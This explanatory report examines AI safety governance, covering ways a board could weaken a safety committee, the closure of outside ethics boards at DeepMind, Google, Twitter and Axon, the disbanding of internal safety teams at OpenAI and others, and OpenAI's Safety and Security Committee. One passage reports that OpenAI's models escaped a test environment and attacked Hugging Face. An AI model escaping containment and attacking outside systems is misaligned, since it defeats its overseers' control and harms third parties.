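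#### Trusts and public authorities

An ordinary contract is also weak because the other party may agree to cancel it for any reason, including a payment. Trustees who hold the special class of shares have less freedom, because they must use its votes for the purpose set out in the trust agreement. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated goal instead of particular people. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its trustees must make sure the company combines profit with its mission and with the interests of people its conduct affects. Morley is a law professor, and all three helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers.

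An agreement with a public authority, such as OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, involves a party that owns no shares in the company and doesn't depend on it for a job. The four directors can't cancel such an agreement on their own unless its terms allow it. But the authority can agree to change it or choose not to enforce it, and a new officeholder may care less about it than the one who signed it.

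### Disabling the committee without abolishing it

The four directors may not need to abolish the committee if they can stop it from working. They could do this in at least five ways, and a clause that prevents one may not prevent the others.

A board that appoints a safety committee by resolution can usually replace the committee's three members with three of the other four directors, or add all four and outvote the original members. To block this, the charter could let the special class elect three directors and reserve the committee's seats for them. Only that class could then remove those directors without cause, meaning without showing misconduct or a similar reason. The charter should also fix the size of the board. The bylaws set it by default, so whoever controls them could add seats until the committee's members were a small minority of the board.

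Cutting the committee's staff would attract less attention. Section 141 doesn't entitle a committee to a budget or technical experts, and three part-time directors can't test an advanced model themselves. A useful clause would guarantee the committee a budget that grows with the company's spending on new models and let it hire its own experts. Those experts would also reduce the members' legal risk, because Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on advice from carefully chosen specialists.

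The directors could instead narrow the committee's remit. They might replace its power to delay releases with a duty to review them, or exempt models the company uses only internally. At Hollinger, Black's amendments similarly kept a committee that had investigated payments to him but withdrew the extra powers the board had just given it. They also required 24 hours' notice to every director before any committee met, and a report to the full board within five days of the meeting. Such rules can be reasonable, but they would also give management's allies warning of an investigation. To prevent directors from narrowing the remit, the charter could list the committee's powers and require the same votes to reduce any of them as to abolish the committee.

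Management could also withhold information from the committee. Anthropic's 2023 agreement with its trustees let them request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but the company could refuse for reasons that, according to Morley and colleagues, included protecting confidential customer information and avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic's charter also gave the trustees advance notice of certain important board actions. A right to request information is of limited use if the committee doesn't know what to ask for, so a stronger clause would require management to report specified events, such as a failed safety test, without being asked. It would also let the committee speak directly to employees and require someone other than management to settle disputes over confidentiality.

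Finally, the company could move the work to another legal entity. A company's charter and bylaws govern only that company, so its safety committee might have no authority over a subsidiary or joint venture that trained the next model. The company could also merge into another whose charter didn't provide for the committee. A clause to prevent both moves would extend the committee's authority to subsidiaries, joint ventures and successors, and require the special class to approve any transfer of models or model weights. The class vote should expressly cover mergers as well as charter amendments, because otherwise a merger could remove a protection that the directors couldn't remove by amending the charter.

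### What public benefit status adds

Public benefit status doesn't directly protect a safety committee, because the directors can weigh the public purpose against profit whether or not the committee exists. The four directors in the example could abolish the committee and promise to consider safety themselves.

Public benefit corporation status mainly gives directors permission to keep an expensive safety committee, because they can point to the public purpose when stockholders complain. Some scholars consider even this permission nearly redundant because courts already give directors of ordinary companies a lot of freedom, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. The MPower ruling of July 2026 suggests that the status matters more when control of a company is changing hands. Directors of an ordinary company must then usually seek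 the best price, while those of a public benefit corporation may also consider what a buyer would do with its safety committee.

The law offers little help if directors use their freedom badly, because section 367 of the Delaware Code lets only stockholders with a large enough stake sue. The usual minimum is a 2% stake, but $2 million of shares is enough if the company is listed. At an AI company worth $500 billion, a 2% stake would cost $10 billion, so only the largest investors could sue before a listing. After a listing, a small fund that cared about safety could buy enough shares to qualify.

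A lawsuit would still be hard to win. If the four directors had read a report on the committee and concluded that the full board could oversee safety better, their decision would probably pass the lenient test that the court applied to MPower's directors.

A company can commit to disclosing more than the law requires. Public benefit corporations must report to stockholders on their public purpose at least every two years. Section 366 of the Delaware Code allows the charter or bylaws to require that the company report more often, make its reports public, or have an outside body certify its work. If the reports had to cover changes to the safety committee, the directors could still weaken the committee, but they would find it harder to do so quietly.

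Stockholders and directors can also give up public benefit status. Delaware had special voting rules for certain charter amendments and mergers by public benefit corporations until the legislature removed them in 2020. The ordinary process is now enough unless the charter is stricter. In the example, four directors could propose the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares could approve it.

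### Who can change the protection?

Anyone who can amend a protection can also remove it. A class vote moves the final decision from the four directors to whoever holds the special shares. If trustees hold those shares, the decision rests with them, or with anyone who can replace or overrule them. Requiring a larger majority doesn't avoid the problem, because if abolishing the committee took 90% of the votes, holders of just over 10% could keep it in place for any reason.

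*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* examines who would correct the trustees at Anthropic. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. A purpose trust has none, so the person who creates it must name someone to enforce it, or a court will. Anthropic's agreement gives the right to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough. The chapter argues that stockholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but presumably not trustees who allowed a profitable and unsafe strategy. If so, the arrangement restrains overzealous trustees better than lax ones.

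Under the 2023 terms, Anthropic also deliberately let a supermajority of stockholders amend the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required share of votes would rise over time. Morley and colleagues call this "a kind of failsafe." It would protect the company from trustees who abused their position, but investors could also use it against trustees who were doing their job.

A company can make the abolition of its safety board less likely by requiring consent from people with different interests. Four directors, a group of trustees and an attorney general are less likely to agree on a reckless change than four directors acting alone. The larger group may also find it harder to agree on a sensible change, such as replacing an incompetent committee.

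People without a formal vote can also put pressure on a board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that employees and suppliers with large stakes in an AI company's future profits can push it away from its mission even when stockholders have little power. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but rehired him within days after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left the board, although the employees had no legal right to remove them.

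## What became of the outside ethics and safety boards?

Five of the best-known outside ethics boards, which date from 2014 to 2019, have all closed or dropped out of public view. OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated without a formal vote because the company could not run without them. Outside boards rely on similar pressure, but a company can usually carry on without its advisers.

### DeepMind's ethics board

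Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014. Google reportedly had to promise to set up an ethics board to get the deal (Popular Science, *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*). Neither company said publicly what the board could do.

The membership was secret too. The Guardian repeatedly asked about the board and received only one answer on the record. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well," but that it was "an internal board" and its discussions were confidential. It may therefore not have included any outsiders. Because of the secrecy, the public couldn't tell whether the board had ever objected to anything, so its members couldn't pressure Google through publicity.

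DeepMind's managers later sought more independence for the whole company. Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021) reports that their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal structure like a nonprofit's. They reportedly argued that no single corporation should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind, according to a news report quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*.

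Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead, so the reviewers would answer to the company that wanted to use that work. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain. The founders probably had their best chance to get a stronger structure in 2014, when they could still refuse to sell.

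### The DeepMind Health reviewers

DeepMind gave another group of reviewers much more freedom. In 2016 it started a business called DeepMind Health, whose Streams app alerted hospital staff to patients who might have acute kidney injury. The Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, had given DeepMind patients' records for the project. DeepMind created an independent review panel in response to concerns about how it was handling the data, according to Research Professional News.

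Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired the nine-member DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, which included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. The panel explained in its second annual report (2018) that members didn't have to sign non-disclosure agreements and could hire outside experts at DeepMind's expense. DeepMind required only that they publish a report every year. They couldn't stop a project, but they could find out about it and tell the public. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies to follow DeepMind's example.

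For their first report, in 2017, the reviewers commissioned their own legal opinion and a security audit that found some minor weaknesses. They also criticized DeepMind Health for doing too little to involve the public, especially given people's worries about its links to Google. A year later they wrote that public engagement had changed more than any other part of the company's work. DeepMind had also dealt with the security weaknesses and published more of its contracts with hospitals.

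It is hard to tell how much of this the panel caused, because a regulator was investigating at the same time. In July 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind the records. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and said, "We got that wrong and we need to do better." The panel had no power to make legal findings.

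In June 2018 the panel asked whether Alphabet, DeepMind's owner, could order DeepMind Health to break a promise, and how much a new chief executive could change. DeepMind Health had made ethical commitments that went beyond the law, and the reviewers wondered, "could this all be ended?" They recommended that the company find ways to make its promises last through a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

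Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google, and DeepMind disbanded the panel. According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent*, the explanation was that the panel had been a governance structure for a UK business, which would now be part of something global. It was unclear at the time whether anyone would continue the panel's work.

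The panel's job disappeared when DeepMind moved the work to another part of the corporate group. DeepMind didn't need to quarrel with the reviewers or criticize their performance. This happened even though, earlier that year, it had appointed three new reviewers and agreed to pay members £6,157 a year, with appointments of up to three years.

### Google's advisory council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019, to consider difficult questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) said that Google planned to publish a report on the council's discussions.

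The eight members included the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former diplomat William Burns. Google also chose Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. The members could advise Google but had no say over its products.

Time reported that within a week, one person had declined the invitation and Google employees had started a petition against another member. That member was James, and Gibbens's appointment revived concerns about military uses of AI, according to Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019). Google ended the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it, saying it couldn't work as intended "in the current environment." The company promised to find other ways to get outside opinions but didn't name a replacement.

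Google closed the council because of a dispute over its membership, not its advice. Google had chosen all the members. The council might have survived if Google had let an independent group choose them, or had guaranteed that the council would last a year. Google's employees had more influence over the council's future than its members did, but they used it to object to a member rather than to defend the council.

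### Twitter's Trust and Safety Council

Twitter set up its Trust and Safety Council in 2016 to advise it on protecting users while preserving free expression. The council dealt with problems such as harassment and child abuse, not the dangers of AI. It began with about 40 organizations and experts and grew to about 100, including groups that worked on human rights and suicide prevention. Its members were volunteers who could comment on planned products and policies but didn't decide what stayed on the site.

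Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On December 8, three members of the company's Trust and Safety Council resigned, saying users' safety was getting worse. Four days later, shortly before the council was due to meet company staff, Twitter dissolved it by email. The company said it still wanted outside advice but no longer considered the council the best way to get it.

Musk had said in October that a new content moderation council would meet before the company made major content decisions or restored banned accounts. He then restored banned accounts without convening one. The old council had lasted more than six years, but it depended on managers who valued its advice, and Musk, the new owner, had not promised to keep it.

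### Axon's AI ethics board

Axon makes Tasers and is the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States. When it launched its AI ethics board in 2018, it promised one or two public reports a year on the board's work, according to Police Magazine. The members were academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. They could only advise, but the board's operating principles required Axon to consult them before announcing a plan such as the armed drones.

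In 2019 the board's first report concluded that facial recognition wasn't reliable enough for body cameras. Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members* reports that Axon pledged to follow the board's recommendation not to use it. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed that the technology raised "serious ethical concerns" but also mentioned its technical limitations, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). Those limitations probably made the technology easier to give up.

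The board's influence seems to have gone further. Axon adopted the board's guidelines for cameras that read license plates, and announced the product 12 months before the first ones went into use to allow time to discuss safeguards. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the departing members also credited the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data and to support laws on license plate readers. They added that Axon had sometimes rejected their advice.

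Axon's ethics board broke with the company over drones armed with Tasers. The board had spent more than a year considering a small trial in which police would use such a drone only when it might save an officer from firing a gun. In spring 2022 the members voted 8–4 against the trial. They also set out the controls Axon would need if it went ahead anyway, and began writing a public report.

On June 2, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a very different plan, under which Axon would place armed drones in schools and other public places and use AI-powered surveillance to help activate them. The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings. Barry Friedman, a law professor who chaired the board, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to consult the members before announcing the plan (*Axon's Ethics Board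 Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

Nine members of Axon's board resigned on June 6. The board had 12 members according to The Markup, which matches the 8–4 vote, but 11 according to Schuett and colleagues. In September, Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon describes the council as independent, but an Axon executive vice president led it.

#### What the resignations achieved

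Axon halted the drone project the same day. Smith had said the previous week that he was pressing ahead (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022), so the resignations very likely helped change his mind. He was also under pressure from people outside the company who were alarmed by the plan.

Axon also gave up fairly little by pausing, because it had no armed drone ready to sell, and the pause didn't last. By April 2023 the company was again describing opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, one of whose devices could make a noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle. In September Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring a Taser drone but had no product to sell. The resignations stopped the project for less than a year, although they may have helped keep drones out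 of schools for longer.

Leaving also gave the members some freedom, and in January 2023 the group published a report calling for accuracy standards, approval by local lawmakers and a human decision before any drone used force. If they had stayed, Axon could have pointed to its ethics board while pursuing a plan the board had opposed.

#### What the resignations cost

In exchange, the critics lost their seats, and at most three members remained. The Markup found that Axon had apparently removed the old board's reports from its website, and that their old address now led to Smith's letter about pausing the drones.

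The members also lost the chance to see products before Axon announced them, which they had considered one of the main benefits of serving. In December 2025, Axon began testing facial recognition on body cameras with police in Edmonton, Canada. About 50 officers took part, and the system compared faces with a watch list of 6,341 people and a second list of 724 people wanted on serious charges. Friedman told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Sentinel Colorado, that Axon should disclose its evaluations of the technology. If he had still chaired the board, he could have asked for them before the trial began.

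*Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025) argues that the technology has become much more accurate since 2019 and that the trial is research, not a product launch. Both points are reasonable, and the board's original objection was partly about reliability. But the paper presents the 2019 decision as Axon's own and doesn't mention the board, which had recommended it. Only Axon's pledge had kept facial recognition off the cameras, so Axon could decide for itself when the problem had been solved.

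Members can resign only once, so threatening to resign may influence a company more than resigning does. The threat works only if the company believes it and would mind losing them. Smith announced the school drones despite the board's pleas, so he either didn't expect the members to leave or thought he could manage without them. At Twitter, three members resigned, and the company minded so little that it dismissed everyone else four days later.

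The vote on the drone trial also suggests why so many people left Axon's board at once. Only eight members had voted against the trial but nine resigned, so at least one who resigned had probably supported it. Members who disagreed about the drones could still agree that Axon should have consulted them. A company that breaks a promise to consult its board may therefore help to unite the members.

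### How the boards compare

| Board | Who chose the members | Who paid them | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's ethics board | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No public announcement |
| DeepMind Health reviewers | DeepMind had the final say | Nobody at first, then DeepMind | DeepMind closed it when the business moved to Google |
| Google's council | Google | Not disclosed | Google closed it after nine days |
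| Twitter's council | Twitter | Nobody | Twitter closed it under a new owner |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Axon | Most members resigned and Axon replaced it |

Who chose the members explains less about what happened to a board than one might expect. DeepMind and Axon both chose people who had criticized them in public, and DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman said he had wanted reviewers "who could be angry and critical" (Suleyman and King, 2017, *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*). A company can pick independent people in good faith and still close their board two years later. But Google's control over appointments turned an argument about one member into a crisis for its whole council.

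Pay seems to have mattered even less. There is no sign that any of the five boards closed for lack of money. The DeepMind Health reviewers initially worked for free to show their independence, but said they couldn't keep doing so as the work became more complex.

The companies' power to abolish their boards mattered most. Google, Twitter and DeepMind each closed a board without needing anyone else's agreement. Two of these closures came after control of the business changed, and a new owner or parent company may see little reason to keep a predecessor's promises. The DeepMind Health reviewers had identified this danger but could not make the company act on their recommendation.

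Nobody could make the companies follow the boards' advice either, except perhaps at DeepMind, if Google's promise of an ethics board was part of the sale contract. After the resignations at Axon, the Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolence, asked stockholders to vote to end the drone project. It complained that Smith still hadn't promised to follow the new council's advice. Ryan Calo, a law professor who had resigned from the old board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop."

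### The boards that don't make the news

These five cases can't show how long a typical outside board lasts. Reporters are more likely to cover a board's closure, especially if members resign in protest, than a board that meets quietly for years, so a list drawn from news reports will make such boards look more fragile than they are. Some failures also go unnoticed, because a company can just stop calling meetings. Without a full list of boards, nobody can work out what share of them survives.

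Some outside boards have lasted longer. Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on posts bind the company, outlasted both Twitter's council and Axon's original board. Axon's replacement council was still in place in October 2026, when Axon (2026) called it a key part of how the company develops products responsibly. It had then existed for about four years, roughly as long as the board it replaced.

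The council has a narrower job than its predecessor. It reviews only a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. Its members are community leaders, academics and advocates of restorative justice from the United States and Britain. In 2023 The Markup found no public reports from the council on Axon's website and no copy of its operating principles. Axon has since published a report on the council's work in 2023.

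A company has little reason to close a board that never obstructs its plans, so a board's survival doesn't show that it is effective. The best evidence of influence would be a plan that the company changed or dropped on the board's advice, as Axon did with facial recognition in 2019. Smith credits the new council with "insights" that guided the Edmonton trial, but he doesn't say what its members recommended or whether any of them objected.

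## What became of the safety teams inside the companies?

Employees who work on safety see models and plans before outside advisers do, but their managers can reassign them at any time. Since 2023, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have each disbanded at least one team that worked on AI ethics or safety.

| Date | Team | Size | Stated reason | Where the work went |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Microsoft's Ethics and Society | About 30 in 2020, about seven at the end | Company-wide layoffs | Product teams and a separate Office of Responsible AI |
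| November 2023 | Meta's Responsible AI | Not known | To bring staff closer to products | Mostly the generative AI group |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment | About 25 after its leaders left | To combine safety with other research | Other research teams |
| October 2024 | OpenAI's AGI Readiness | Not known | None reported, but its leader was leaving | Other teams |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's Mission Alignment | About seven | Routine reorganization | Members took other roles |

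According to the newsletter Platformer, Microsoft moved most of its team to other parts of the company in October 2022 and eliminated the small remaining group five months later. The company still had people working on responsible AI, but those who had helped product designers apply its principles no longer worked together.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's existing methods relied on people to judge a system's behavior, and the company expected those methods to fail once people could no longer follow what the system was doing. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then put it to work on the problem with vast amounts of computing power.

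The plan therefore depended on access to chips. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models.

OpenAI promised its safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not of what it bought later. If the company's supply grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year.

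About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% under any of these interpretations. It got a much smaller share of the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. OpenAI's researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

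The team still produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. But one source said the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, shares or both. Others have since supported their account under their own names. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, testified to the US Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful."

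#### The departures of Sutskever and Leike

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). Sutskever also sat on the board and voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. He lost his seat after Altman returned. According to Kahn's sources, he never came back to work and had no further role in directing the team. They said he had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power.

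Five sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, but another said the team had been short from the start. If the five are right, the team may have suffered because its leader had turned against the chief executive. A shortage from the start would mean that OpenAI made a public promise without arranging to keep it, which would be worse for the credibility of its other pledges.

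Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members of their team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

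At the time, employees who resigned from OpenAI over safety could lose a lot of money by explaining why. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back shares they had already earned if they criticized it or even admitted that this clause existed. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company would fix its paperwork.

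More safety researchers left that summer, including another co-founder, John Schulman, and several others named by Fortune (2024) in August. Fortune (2024) later reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left over the months preceding August.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike on X. They thanked him and said OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model." They emphasized testing models already in development more than theoretical work on controlling future ones. Their answer suggests that OpenAI was changing its priorities as well as reorganizing its teams.

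Five US senators then asked whether OpenAI would honor the 20% promise. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, asked the company to describe its steps if it would, and to state the actual percentage if it would not. OpenAI answered that it was keeping the promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman repeated the commitment on X the next day (NDTV, 2024).

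OpenAI also told the senators that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. The original announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. However, it reserved the computing power for the problem of controlling superintelligence, and described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. Counting that work toward the 20% would therefore go beyond what OpenAI announced.

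The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the literal promise. Outsiders can't check its progress, because OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 or how much of that went to this research. The team couldn't enforce the promise, because it rested on a public announcement and the executives named in Kahn's account controlled the chips.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

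OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and said restrictions on what he could publish were one reason he left. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its staff to other teams.

Some of the work appears to have ended with the team. One policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage resigned soon afterward and told colleagues that she no longer saw a place at OpenAI for the kind of research she did. This included testing for dangerous capabilities and studying how to govern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Hers is only one case, but it shows how a company can lose a team's expertise even if it offers every member a new job.

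Mission Alignment was a smaller team meant, in OpenAI's words, to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values." OpenAI confirmed in February 2026 that it had given the members other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist." By August, Achiam, ethics chief Chloé Bakalar and head of safety Johannes Heidecke had all left OpenAI.

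### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team was more directly connected to OpenAI's promise to stop, because it tested models for the dangers listed in the company's safety framework. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, but OpenAI denied it.

An OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

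Both accounts describe senior people responsible for separate subjects, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that OpenAI doesn't dispute this. The work has continued, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, the team's leader, who had joined from Anthropic in February, stayed to work on the risks of self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

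OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the Preparedness specialists still form a team. Constantin's original article concluded that no single team "now holds the whole picture." Her outlet later added OpenAI's denial and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report. OpenAI's statement names the head of safety but doesn't say who now leads Preparedness, how many people belong to it, or whether they assess each model together. If the specialists still share their results and reach a joint judgment, OpenAI's description is fair. If each reports separately to Jain, the Financial Times is closer to the truth, even if the group keeps its name.

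The closure reported by the Financial Times may have been the end of a long process more than a sudden decision. In July 2024 OpenAI reassigned the preparedness team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to become what he called an "intern" on a healthcare team. OpenAI announced neither change publicly, according to the newsletter Obsolete. A spokesperson told the newsletter in April 2025 that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group, the management committee that reviews risks, had taken over all safety governance.

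The timing still invited suspicion because, a few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* repeated the Financial Times' account that the change was part of "streamlining" before OpenAI's stock-market listing, after Altman had asked staff to drop "side quests." There is no evidence that the attack caused the reorganization. But the attack involved more than one specialty, since it required hacking skill and the models were acting outside their instructions.

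### Should safety staff have their own team?

Musk has defended having no separate safety group. In early 2026, former employees of xAI, his AI company, told The Verge that its safety organization had effectively ceased to function. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job. Both can be true, since a company can expect everyone to care about safety and still have no working safety organization. His reply also raises a serious question about whether such an organization is the best way to make products safer.

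#### The case for spreading specialists out

The people who build a model make many decisions that affect its safety long before release. They choose the training data, decide which behavior to reward and set limits on what the model may do. A safety specialist who works with them can catch a problem while it is still easy to fix. A separate safety team may not see the model until the company has set a launch date, when any objection would delay the release.

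Two weeks after the Superalignment leaders resigned, The Information reported that several AI safety experts thought it might have been a mistake to keep the team apart from OpenAI's other researchers, partly because this could create an "us-versus-them dynamic." It also reported that critics doubted the new structure, partly because it seemed to put more power directly under Altman.

The Superalignment team's experience partly supports the experts' view. The team had its own name, a famous leader and a public promise of resources, but it still couldn't get enough chips. Researchers inside a larger group might have shared that group's computing budget instead of competing for their own.

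#### The case for keeping them together

Specialists who work together can also object as a group. Suppose eight people test a model, and each finds a problem that seems tolerable by itself. If they share an office and a manager, they can compare notes, notice that the problems make each other worse, and send the directors one warning signed by all eight. If they work in four product groups, each may raise a minor concern with a manager who wants to launch on time. The joint warning then goes unwritten even if no one would have suppressed it, because no one sees all the problems together.

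A safety team also protects its members, because a manager can dismiss one worried employee as difficult more easily than a whole team whose job is to raise concerns. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all." If that is true, reassigning him did as much damage as closing a department would have.

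Keeping people in one team doesn't guarantee that they know what is going on, though. Another former employee told Obsolete that information about OpenAI's safety procedures was so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it, even though OpenAI had dedicated safety teams for much of that period.

The better arrangement depends on the work. People who test current models probably do more good close to the engineers who can fix them. Long-term research is easier to lose inside a product group, because a group with a launch next month will usually find something more urgent for its researchers to do. A group that doesn't report to the people launching a model also has to combine the findings on different dangers into one judgment about it.

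A company can place specialists in product groups and also keep a small central team with its own computing budget and direct access to the board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group brings the findings together, so OpenAI may say that it already has something similar. But the group consists of staff and only makes recommendations, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework didn't name the group's members.

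### What evidence would settle the question?

It would help if companies counted the people who spent most of their time on safety before a reorganization and again a year later. Spreading specialists across other teams should leave that number about the same or higher, while a steady fall would mean the company had slowly closed the team. The few public figures on OpenAI come mostly from journalists and former employees, and they show that many people left in 2024 but not how many replacements the company hired.

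Reporting lines are easier to disclose and just as important. A specialist whose pay and promotion depend on a product head has a reason to keep quiet, even if they also report to a safety executive. OpenAI has said that its research leaders for cybersecurity and the other severe risks report to Jain. It didn't say in that statement whether the people under them also answer to product managers, or whether Jain can take a disagreement to the directors without Altman's approval.

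Computing budgets may be the most revealing evidence of whether safety work continued, because researchers can't test or study large models without chips. If a company really moved its safety work into other groups, those groups would still be using the computing power. The Superalignment case shows that a company pledging a percentage of its computing power must also say what the percentage is a share of, which work counts toward it, and when it will provide the chips.

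Pre-release tests come closest to showing whether safety work affects decisions, and outsiders know a little more about them. Sources told Fortune that staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to Obsolete, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions weren't very fair. Shorter tests aren't always worse, since automation can speed them up, but a company that had only become more efficient could show that it was still running the same tests.

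When companies release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on its safety tests. That same month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model wasn't at the frontier of AI. Even a full report usually leaves out the most relevant facts, such as which tests the staff wanted to run but couldn't, and whether anyone asked for a delay. OpenAI could clear up much of the dispute over Preparedness by publishing who leads the team and whether its members sign a joint assessment before each release.

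## Can OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee halt a release, and can it be dissolved?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the formal right to halt a release, even one that Altman has approved. Neither Altman nor the commercial company's board can dissolve it, because it is a committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and it isn't clear whether California could stop them from dissolving the committee or could only require advance notice.

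### From advice to halting power

OpenAI's board set up the committee on May 28, 2024, soon after the company began training a new flagship model. Four directors led it, including Altman and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, and five senior employees also served. Counting Altman, six of the nine original members worked for the company whose safety they were judging. OpenAI gave the committee 90 days to review the company's safeguards and asked only for recommendations, so all decisions stayed with the full board.

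Kolter, who runs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, joined the board and the committee in August 2024, when OpenAI still listed Altman as a committee member. A month later the board made the committee an independent oversight body with Kolter as chair. TIME reported that Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee. Three other directors stayed: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general; and Nicole Seligman, Sony's former general counsel.

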